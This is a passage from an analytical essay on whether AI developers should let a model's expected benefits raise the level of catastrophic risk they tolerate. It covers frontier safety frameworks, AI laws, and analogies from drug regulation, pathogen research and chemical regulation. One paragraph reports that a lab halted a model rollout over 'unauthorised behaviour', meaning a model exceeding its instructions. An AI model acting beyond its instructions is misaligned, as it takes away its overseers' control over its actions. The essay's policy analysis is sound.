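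The release test is about the remaining risk, so on paper OpenAI can't use a model's expected benefits, such as a cure for cancer, to justify weak safeguards. But the framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently". Managers who expect great benefits from a model may judge its safeguards sufficient sooner, and nobody outside the company would see that benefits had influenced them. Anthropic's new policy at least requires the company to state such a judgement openly.

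OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements, regardless of benefits, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Google DeepMind built its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under the September 2025 version, before the general release of a model that reaches such a level, DeepMind must make a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company doesn't define "acceptable" numerically. When it introduced the framework in 2024, it acknowledged that strict safeguards could slow innovation and restrict access,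 and it wanted to balance these drawbacks against the risks. DeepMind therefore considers benefits when it decides how strict its safeguards should be, much as British operators do when a precaution makes a product less useful.

Meta considers benefits more openly, assessing them alongside risks when it decides what to do with a model. Under the Frontier AI Framework it published in February 2025, Meta stops developing a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, unless it can reduce the risk. If a model would significantly help an attacker but wouldn't be enough on its own, Meta limits it to internal use until safeguards lower the risk to a moderate level.

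On paper, Meta comes closer to the combined rule than the other three companies. Benefits can affect how it treats a model at the moderate level, but they don't allow it to release one above that level. However, the upper limits are capability thresholds, and the word "uniquely" makes the stricter one depend on what rivals already offer, which raises the baseline problem described earlier.

### The December 2025 evaluation

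Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it reduces them, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52% of the available marks, considerably more than the best policy scored. Copying would help little with risk tolerance, which none of the twelve policies fully defined.

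A score of 35% doesn't mean that a company removes 35% of the risk, and a company might behave better than its policy requires. The evaluation also came before Anthropic's rewrite. But it still bears on the argument about benefits, because without a stated limit nobody can tell whether a developer has kept risk under a ceiling or accepted more risk for an attractive product.

### Laws and international commitments

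At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the four discussed above, agreed to specify the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise makes no exception for very beneficial models, so the commitments have the form of a fixed ceiling. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments where appropriate, and can define them by capabilities instead of probabilities.

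Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on model capabilities, and explain how they will use these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also include a safety margin for uncertainty about the danger, the assessment and the safeguards, and may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

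California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews those safeguards before deployment. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's June 2025 version would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties much like California's.

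| Text | Harm it covers | Highest probability allowed | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Role of benefits in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Severe risks | None stated | Each company | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale "systemic" risks | None stated | Each developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | None stated |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | None stated | Each developer | None stated |
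| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely as in California | None stated | Each developer | None stated |

The model in the opening example would fall within the American laws, since an epidemic with 100,000 deaths far exceeds 50. But the figure of 50 only determines which harms count. A Californian developer could publish a risk limit of one in a million or one in a thousand, and either way its main duty would be to follow its own framework. That framework could also include a benefit-weighted rule. The European safety margin is more demanding, because a developer whose estimate is just under its limit has to explain why that is safe enough, but the developer still chooses the limit.

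New York's original ban might have indirectly made a model's benefits relevant in court. American courts often judge whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the danger against the usefulness of the conduct and the burden of avoiding harm. A developer could then have defended a release by showing how valuable the model was, and a judge rather than the developer would have made the final decision. Now that the ban is gone, neither state's law has courts decide whether a risk is unreasonable.

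### Three decisions in late 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the first to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model. It gave only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

This is how a test based on safeguards is meant to work. OpenAI withheld the most dangerous functions, which reduced the risk while keeping most of the model's usefulness. Benefits probably affected how OpenAI released the model, since it would have had little reason to give anyone the full cyber capabilities if those capabilities had no legitimate use. But its framework required OpenAI only to show that the safeguards were sufficient, not to weigh Astra's benefits against the remaining risk. A supporter of a fixed ceiling would ask how large that risk was,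 and the framework has no figure to compare the answer with.

OpenAI made the opposite choice about GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of the month. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, it halted the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The case doesn't show whether OpenAI was weighing benefits against risk or applying a strict ceiling, which might well have led to the same decision. Capability is not the same as benefit, and a more capable model may also do more damage when it exceeds its instructions. OpenAI may only have meant that it had not yet found a way to make the model both powerful and obedient.

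Anthropic announced a broader delay on 30 November. It paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models in its own AI research. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

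Amodei cites AI's benefits as a reason not to stop developing it altogether. WPXI quotes him as calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because of its "great benefits", and because he believes it can be made safe. For individual models, he wants the law to block training or deployment when capabilities cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. As reported, that proposal contains no exception for especially useful models, which makes it much closer to a fixed ceiling than the test in his own company's policy.

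UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that he would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. They wanted the limits to be flexible, so someone would still have to decide what could justify raising them.

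## When balancing has worked and failed: drugs, pathogen research and chemicals

Drug regulators accept dangerous treatments for dangerous diseases, and people who want benefits to raise the tolerated risk from AI often cite this practice. But these regulators weigh benefits under unusually good conditions. Companies have already tested the drug on patients, the people who risk the side effects are the ones hoping to get better, and the company or the regulator can take a bad drug off the market. Weighing the benefits of engineering more transmissible viruses is much harder, and the dispute over that research may be a better guide to catastrophic AI risk.

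### How the US drug regulator weighs benefits

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is effective and safe. Since any drug can have side effects, the FDA counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains how the agency's reviewers make that judgement.

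FDA reviewers begin with the condition, asking how severe it is and how it affects people's lives. They then look at existing treatments and the patients for whom those treatments don't work well. Next they assess how large the drug's benefits are, how long they last, and whether the trials measured something patients care about. They then consider how serious and how common the side effects are, whether patients recover from them, and whether doctors can predict or prevent them. The FDA can manage a risk with warnings, restrictions on who may take the drug, or further studies after approval. At each step the reviewers record the evidence, the gaps in it and their conclusions, then reach an overall judgement.

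The framework contains no formula and sets no maximum risk. The FDA says it accepts less risk from a drug if patients already have safer options, or if the drug is meant to prevent disease in healthy people. It accepts more risk and more uncertainty if the disease is serious and has no good treatment.

However, the company must first provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. It can't justify a dangerous side effect with a plausible theory about curing cancer. Under a benefit-weighted threshold for AI, a regulator might accept a forecast as evidence of benefit unless the rule set a similar standard of proof.

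### Natalizumab and RotaShield

Natalizumab is an antibody used to treat multiple sclerosis, a disease in which immune cells attack the nervous system and repeated attacks can leave people disabled. The drug keeps these cells out of the brain. According to *Updates and advances in multiple sclerosis neurotherapeutics*, in trials it cut relapses by 67% and the risk of worsening disability by 42%. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one-year results from two trials.

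Three patients soon developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), an infection in which a normally dormant virus destroys brain tissue, and two of them died. As *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* recounts, the manufacturer withdrew the drug in February 2005. After a review of everyone who had taken it in trials, the FDA allowed it back in June 2006 with stronger warnings, and only for patients taking no other multiple sclerosis drugs.

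At that point researchers put the risk of PML at about one in 1,000, but it turned out to be higher. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* puts the risk at about 4 in 1,000, with 70% to 75% of those patients surviving, or roughly one death for every 900 people treated. The risk grows after two years of treatment, so one-year results could not have shown that increase.

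Even so, natalizumab stayed on the market, partly because doctors had learned which patients were most at risk. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* reports a risk of 0.07 in 1,000 for patients whose blood shows no antibodies to the virus. For patients with antibodies, the risk over six years is 17 in 1,000, or 27 in 1,000 if they have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. Patients with antibodies therefore face more than 200 times the risk, and a blood test can identify them so that they can choose another drug.

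The FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in August 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children, and the vaccine gave about 80% protection against severe illness. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, a bowel blockage that may require surgery. The manufacturer consulted the FDA and withdrew the vaccine that October, by which time there were 101 confirmed cases (*The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*). *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* puts the added risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants.

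| Product | Who takes it | Serious harm | Frequency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natalizumab | People with multiple sclerosis | Brain infection, often fatal | 1 in 1,000 by the 2006 estimate, later 4 in 1,000 | Returned to the market |
| RotaShield | Healthy infants | Blocked bowel | 1 to 2 in 10,000 | Withdrawn in the US |
| Later rotavirus vaccines | Healthy infants | Blocked bowel | 1 to 6 in 100,000 | Still in use |

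The more dangerous product survived because its users were already ill and had more to gain. Rotavirus killed only 20 to 60 American children a year. If the roughly four million American infants born each year had all received RotaShield, 400 to 800 would have suffered a blocked bowel. Doctors can usually treat that condition if they catch it early, so the vaccine might still have saved more lives than it took. Its withdrawal therefore suggests that a net saving of lives was not enough to justify a vaccine for healthy infants.

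The vaccine's benefit would have been much larger in poor countries, where rotavirus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the American withdrawal prudent but argues that the failure to test and use RotaShield elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. That estimate is probably near the upper end of the plausible range. At 80% protection, a vaccine that reached every child would have prevented roughly three to five million deaths in a decade, but no programme reaches every child. Preventing even a tenth of those deaths would still have far outweighed the vaccine's harm.

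These cases are good evidence for letting benefits raise the tolerated risk. A fixed ceiling of one serious injury in 20,000 people would have kept both products off the market everywhere, including places where RotaShield would have saved many lives. Supporters of a fixed ceiling for AI therefore need to explain why AI is different from a drug.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

One difference is that the FDA can look at measured benefits. When it readmitted natalizumab, it weighed a known fall in relapses against a known number of infections. Defenders of benefit weighting can answer that AI developers could run trials too. A hospital could randomly assign doctors to work with or without a model and compare how their patients fare. If the model saved lives, the developer would have evidence much like a drug company's.

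Critics can reply that such a trial measures only a small part of what developers promise. Nobody can run a trial of a cure that a model might help discover in ten years, and developers often replace a model before a long study of it ends. It would be reasonable to give much more credit for benefits that trials have shown than for the rest. On that basis, a medical model's benefits could justify tolerating some extra risk, but probably nowhere near a measurable chance of catastrophe.

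Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. The two later rotavirus vaccines were each tested in a trial of more than 60,000 infants, and neither trial linked the vaccine to intussusception. Doctors found the small added risk only after millions of children had received the vaccines. According to *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*, the trials could not have detected a risk below one in 10,000. If each of a developer's models had a one in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic, the developer could release thousands of them before one caused an epidemic.

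Drugs and AI also differ in who bears the risk. A patient with multiple sclerosis can weigh the chance of a brain infection against the chance of losing the ability to walk, and can refuse the drug. The argument from consent rests on the fact that people exposed to an AI-assisted epidemic can't refuse. Defenders of balancing can point out that drug regulators also consider outsiders. The FDA considers the risk to people who misuse opioids prescribed for someone else, and it considers the spread of infection when it reviews vaccines. Defenders can add that nearly everyone would benefit from better medicine, so the people at risk from AI would share in the gains.

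Both points are correct, but they support weighing benefits only if the gains reach the people at risk. In the opioid example, the FDA also counted harm to outsiders against a drug rather than dismissing that harm because the patient benefited. A regulator following the medical model closely would have to show that the people bearing most of the risk from AI could expect to gain from AI, rather than adding up benefits worldwide.

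The FDA can also correct its mistakes. Three cases of PML were enough to stop natalizumab, and 15 reports were enough to raise the alarm about RotaShield. Defenders may say that AI developers can act even faster, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or disable it within minutes. It can also first release a model's capabilities to a small group of users, as OpenAI did with the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

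But the company can't recall a model that thieves have copied, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) it has published, or instructions that a user has already saved. Most importantly, drug injuries occur one patient at a time, so the early cases serve as a warning, whereas a catastrophe may happen before there is any clear sign of it. Withdrawing a model is most useful against harms that build up gradually, such as fraud or bad medical advice, and the comparison with drugs works well for those harms.

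Even in medicine, withdrawing a product can do harm. *Catastrophic outcome of patients with a rebound after Natalizumab treatment discontinuation* describes the severe rebound of disease that some patients suffer when they stop taking the drug. If hospitals came to depend on an AI model, a regulator would find it harder to shut the model down than to have refused it at the start.

### Experiments that make viruses more transmissible

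In 2012 two research groups reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. They hoped to learn which mutations might let the virus cause a human pandemic, so that health officials could look for those mutations in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape, or that someone would copy it. People call this work gain-of-function research, although the term also covers many harmless experiments.

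Pathogen research is more like releasing a powerful AI model than drug approval is. Most of the people at risk live far from the laboratory and have no say in its work, the benefits depend on later discoveries, and nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated the risk that such research would cause a pandemic. Staff in American high-security laboratories had four reported infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory each year. Computer models suggested a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this work.

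To estimate deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They concluded that each laboratory-year would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. (Their article gives two million as the lowest death toll in a pandemic, but their inputs imply about 17 million, which fits the 2,000 figure.) They presented the calculation as an illustration and listed reasons it might be too high, including the extra precautions in the best laboratories.

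Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two ferret studies, replied that the risk in his Rotterdam laboratory was negligible. He noted in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that none of the infections in the American reports involved a virus. He therefore began with a rate below one infection per 70,000 worker-years and reduced it for each of his laboratory's precautions. The table uses the upper end of his estimate.

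| Step | Effect | Chance per worker per year |
|---|---|---|
| Infections in the American reports | Starting point | 1 in 70,000 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | Divide by 10 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination | Prevents 65% | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs | Prevent 80% | 1 in 10 million |
| Infection spreads to others | 60% chance | 1 in 17 million |
| Treated workers release less virus | Divide by 100 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
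| Quarantine | Divide by 100 | 1 in 170 billion |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | Divide by 2 | 1 in 330 billion |

By one estimate, an infection that spreads would occur less than once in 33 billion years in a laboratory with ten workers. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a pandemic once in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

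In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called Fouchier's factor of 10 arbitrary and objected to both of his factors of 100. Together, the three factors lower his risk estimate 100,000-fold. Without them, his method would give one spreading infection in 330,000 years. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that vaccines and drugs would make a worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times, and only if someone noticed the infection early.

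They also challenged his starting point. If an event has not occurred in n trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could be about 0.15% a year, almost as high as their original 0.2%. Fouchier's precautions would also do nothing if someone took the virus elsewhere by mistake. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it was harmless.

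Lipsitch and Inglesby seem to have the stronger argument. Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years is too long to be credible, since a mistake in the analysis is far more likely. But their own figure of 0.2% may also be wrong, because it came from laboratories of many kinds, and Fouchier could reply that researchers had done ferret transmission studies for a decade without a recorded infection.

Because of this disagreement, neither kind of threshold would have given a regulator a clear answer. Under a fixed ceiling of one in a million a year, Fouchier's laboratory would have passed by a factor of more than 30,000 on his numbers and failed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on his critics'. If the regulator had weighed benefits instead, the laboratory would have had to save at least 2,000 lives a year to break even on the critics' numbers. On Fouchier's, it would have had to save one life every 24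 years, even with the critics' worst death toll of 1.4 billion.

### Speculative benefits and safer alternatives

The argument about benefits was just as unresolved. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to comparing the experiments with doing nothing, since the same money could pay for safer research or better vaccines. They accepted that the experiments might lead to discoveries nobody could foresee, but argued that the replacement research might too. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) took a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for experiments on people. Under that test, researchers may put lives at risk only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method would produce them.

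Supporters of the research could name a practical benefit. CDC scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret experiments had identified as dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether strains with those mutations were more dangerous than others. One of the mutations identified as dangerous was missing from the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic, so officials who relied on such a list might have dismissed that virus.

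Fouchier had also argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. His critics replied that this would reduce the benefits along with the risk. If only a quarter of the altered strains are dangerous to humans, the expected harm from an accident is a quarter of what it would be if they all were, but health officials who use the results to choose which wild viruses to pursue will waste their effort three times out of four.

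Regulators could make the same check on an AI company. If the company says its model is too unreliable in the laboratory to help a terrorist, it should not also claim that the model will transform vaccine research. Both claims can sometimes be true, because safeguards may block dangerous requests while allowing legitimate ones, and designing a vaccine takes different skills from making a virus. But evidence that a model is weak in biology should usually lower estimates of both its risk and its benefit.

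### The 2016 assessment and later US policy

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals. It then commissioned the kind of assessment that Lipsitch and Inglesby had called for. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, described how his firm, Gryphon Scientific, carried out the assessment over eight months. The firm quantified the risk of accidents and partly quantified the risk of theft or attack. It assessed the benefits separately and qualitatively.

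This made the two sides hard to compare. The government had also asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but the firm could say only how much more dangerous an altered virus was than a natural one. A fivefold increase might take the yearly risk from one in a billion to one in 200 million, or from one in 1,000 to one in 200. Modest benefits could justify a risk of one in 200 million, but it would be hard to find benefits that justified a risk of one in 200.

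Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explained why they could not estimate the absolute risk. Human error was the main source of risk, but laboratories had barely studied it, so the firm had to borrow error rates mostly from the aerospace and nuclear industries. It estimated that a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and did not know how many high-security laboratories it had. They wrote that the debate over what level of risk was acceptable could not be settled without an absolute figure.

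AI regulators could learn from this by collecting reports of near misses before they need numerical risk estimates. The United States began collecting such reports in aviation after a 1974 crash that killed 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a similar system for laboratories. AI companies could report cases in which safeguards failed without causing serious harm. These reports would improve risk estimates as much under a fixed ceiling as under a benefit-weighted threshold.

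The federal advisers who received the assessment proposed case-by-case review rather than a numerical limit. In *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a working group concluded that only a small subset of the experiments needed extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits did not justify the risks. Reviewers would consider scientific merit along with legal, ethical and public health concerns.

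The government largely followed this advice and lifted the funding pause in December 2017. Under its new framework, reviewers had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that no equally effective, safer method was available. But outsiders could not easily check how reviewers applied either test. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish its reviews in advance and to have senior officials approve the experiments.

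A broader oversight policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a replacement policy, which they had 120 days to do. The order followed years of argument about whether Covid-19 had begun with a laboratory accident. Over eleven years, the government had moved from a pause to case-by-case balancing and back to a pause, without ever stating how much risk it would accept.

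This history shows that a government can require officials to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk without giving them the means to do it. Anthropic is in much the same position as those officials when it writes its risk-benefit determinations. The history doesn't prove that balancing led to bad decisions, since nobody can say which rejected experiments would have been safe or which approved ones were too dangerous.

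### The Delaney Clause

American food law began with the opposite approach. Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, the FDA can't approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk or large the benefit. Congress applied the same rule to colour additives in 1960. This fixed ceiling of zero was fairly easy to apply at first, because laboratory tests then detected only substantial amounts of a chemical.

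As tests improved, the clause began to apply to risks that hardly anyone would worry about. The FDA tried to approve two dyes whose lifetime cancer risks it put at no more than one in 19 billion and one in nine million. In 1987 a federal court ruled that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks.

The clause could also block a new pesticide that left tiny traces of a carcinogen in processed food, while farmers went on using older products that were more dangerous in other ways. After another court refused to allow an exception in 1992, Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996. It replaced the ban with a standard of "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has generally taken to mean a lifetime cancer risk of around one in a million.

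Congress mostly replaced a ceiling of zero with a low ceiling above zero, and it gave benefits only a small role. The case therefore gives only limited support to benefit weighting, though supporters might cite it as a failure of a fixed ceiling. The EPA may keep an existing limit for a carcinogenic residue that fails the new standard if the pesticide prevents a greater danger to consumers or a serious disruption of the food supply. Even then, a second ceiling applies. The yearly risk can't exceed ten times the normal limit, and the lifetime risk can't exceed twice the normal limit.

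The clause still applies to food additives and dyes. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke its approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes tumours in male rats through a process that the agency said does not occur in humans.

A similar problem could arise with capability thresholds for AI. The Delaney Clause bans food additives that can cause cancer, however unlikely they are to do so at the dose people eat. If a law banned any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, better tests would eventually show that almost every capable model could help slightly. A regulator could avoid this by setting a minimum size for the effect, but would then be back to deciding how much risk to accept.

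### Chemicals and the asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict industrial chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". The agency had to weigh the danger against the chemical's benefits and the cost of restricting it, and choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection.

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges looked at products separately and found that banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives over thirteen years for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million per life. They also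 faulted the agency for not properly considering milder measures or the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos.

For the next 25 years the EPA did not use that part of the law to ban another chemical already on the market. Critics of benefit weighting can reasonably cite this as a warning. If the EPA failed to get rid of asbestos when weighing its benefits, a regulator might struggle to stop an AI model whose dangers are much less certain and whose maker can afford better lawyers.

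But the drug law also weighs benefits, and the FDA regularly refuses drugs. The most important difference is who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product's benefits outweigh the risks before selling it, whereas under the 1976 law a chemical stayed on sale unless the EPA could show that the benefits of a restriction justified its cost. Since evidence about catastrophic AI risk is poor, the burden of proof would often decide the outcome under a benefit-weighted threshold. The asbestos case is therefore a strong argument against putting that burden on the regulator, but a weaker one against considering benefits at all.

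The dispute over pipe also shows why it matters whether regulators weigh benefits for a whole category or for each product. The ban as a whole saved lives at a reasonable price, but parts of it did not. The same problem arises when Anthropic counts benefits across the whole company.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. The agency then considers costs and benefits when choosing among possible restrictions. It can also grant temporary exemptions, for instance for a critical use with no feasible safer alternative.

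In 2024 the EPA used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. It gave some chlorine manufacturers up to twelve years to replace the asbestos in their equipment, partly because water companies use chlorine to disinfect drinking water. The EPA considered benefits when it decided how quickly the ban would take effect, but not when it found that the risk was unreasonable.

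The 2016 change suggests a practical order for AI decisions. A regulator could first decide whether a model's risk was acceptable, without hearing about its benefits, and consider the benefits only when choosing safeguards or a timetable. The change doesn't show that officials can keep benefits out of the first decision entirely, since the law sets no numerical limit for unreasonable risk and they may have a product's usefulness in mind when they judge it. The exemptions would be harder to copy, because a chlorine plant that keeps its asbestos for a few more years endangers mainly its own workers, while an exempted AI model that could help start an epidemic would endanger everyone.

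## How optimistic forecasts of AI's benefits raise the tolerated risk

A benefit-weighted threshold relies on a forecast of a system's benefits, so if that forecast is too high, the regulator will accept too much risk.

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a system's true benefit is 10 units, so its break-even risk is about 1%. If its developer forecasts a benefit of 50 units and the regulator believes the forecast, the limit rises to 4.8%, and a system with a 4% risk passes.

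| | If the benefit is 50, as forecast | If the benefit is 10, the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (96% chance) | 48 | 9.6 |
| Expected loss (4% chance) | 40 | 40 |
| Net value | +8 | −30.4 |

Everyone in this example agrees about the danger. The regulator approves a system that seems to be worth 8 but actually causes society a net loss of 30.4, solely because the developer overstated the benefit. If the developer also treated the limit as an allowance and cut its safety spending until the risk reached 4.8%, the net loss would rise to about 38, nearly as much as the 40 by which it had exaggerated the benefit.

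Under a fixed ceiling of 1%, the forecast would do no harm. But if the forecast of 50 were correct and the risk were 2%, the ceiling would block a system with a net value of 29.

### How a benefit of 10 becomes a forecast of 50

Companies usually know more than anyone else about their own models, so regulators will be tempted to rely on their forecasts. But a company that knows the rule can work out how much benefit it must forecast for its risk to be tolerated. For a risk of 4%, the forecast must be above about 42. The benefit of a medical model might depend on how many hospitals adopt it, how many patients they treat with it, how much it helps each patient, and how many years pass before it is replaced by something better. If these factors are multiplied together, overstating each by 50% would overstate the total about fivefold (1.5⁴ is about 5.1), even though none of the four estimates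 would look absurd.

People who overestimate AI's benefits may believe their own forecasts. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, attribute bad forecasts for public projects to both unintended optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. A regulator usually can't tell which is at work. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Amodei knows the technology well, and his company makes money from it. But he had also recently called for slower AI development, which someone interested only in sales would be unlikely to do. He is probably sincere, though his forecast can still be too high.

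Forecasters can also reach 50 by counting benefits that people would have had anyway. They should measure benefits against the best alternative, but they easily overlook an alternative that belongs to a rival or that researchers haven't published yet. If a new model will help discover drugs worth 50, and existing models would have helped discover drugs worth 40 in the same period, the new model's benefit is 10.

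Forecasters may also assume that gains will arrive quickly. Suppose a model could bring benefits of 10 a year for five years, until a better one replaces it, for a forecast total of 50. If hospitals need four years to approve the model, train their staff and change their procedures, only one year of benefit is left, and the total falls to 10.

The benefit of a large total gain also depends on who receives it. Economists often assume an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. On that assumption, $1 billion paid to households with incomes of $200,000 does a quarter as much good as the same sum paid to households with incomes of $50,000. A forecaster who assumes everyone will share the gains will overstate the benefit if most of the money goes to AI companies' shareholders and best-paid customers.

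### The optimizer's curse

A careful, impartial forecaster could avoid all these errors and still be subject to the optimizer's curse, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. When people pick the option with the highest estimated value, they tend to overestimate that value if the estimates are noisy, even if each one is unbiased.

Suppose five developers have each built a model with a true benefit of 10. Their honest estimates of the benefit are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds fall between 6 and 14. The highest of five such estimates averages about 14.7, which is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The developer who made it will tolerate a risk of about 1.4%, although the break-even risk is 1%.

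| Number of developers | Average of the highest estimate | Risk that developer would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 12.3 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 14.7 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 1.7% |

If each model had a risk of 1.2%, a developer with an accurate estimate would hold back, but the boldest would usually go ahead, with an expected net loss of about 2. That is small compared with the loss of 30.4 caused by a fivefold exaggeration. The curse gets worse as estimates get noisier, though. With a standard deviation of 8, the highest of five estimates would average 19.3, and the boldest developer would tolerate a risk of 1.9%.

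Flyvbjerg and Bester describe the same effect in government. If officials build only the projects with favorable estimates, those projects will tend to have overestimated benefits, even if every analyst was honest. An AI regulator would have this problem too, because companies with low estimates of their models' benefits would be less likely to apply.

### The record of large public projects

Researchers have the most data on benefit forecasts for roads, railways and other public works. Flyvbjerg and Bester collected data on 2,062 projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. They compared the actual construction costs and first-year benefits, such as the number of passengers, with the forecasts officials had when they decided to build.

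| Type of project | Projects with data on benefits | Actual benefit as a share of forecast | Actual cost as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 4 | 42% | 141% |
| Rail | 74 | 66% | 140% |
| Tunnels | 23 | 81% | 136% |
| Dams | 84 | 89% | 196% |
| Roads | 532 | 96% | 124% |
| All eight types | 786 | 94% | 139% |

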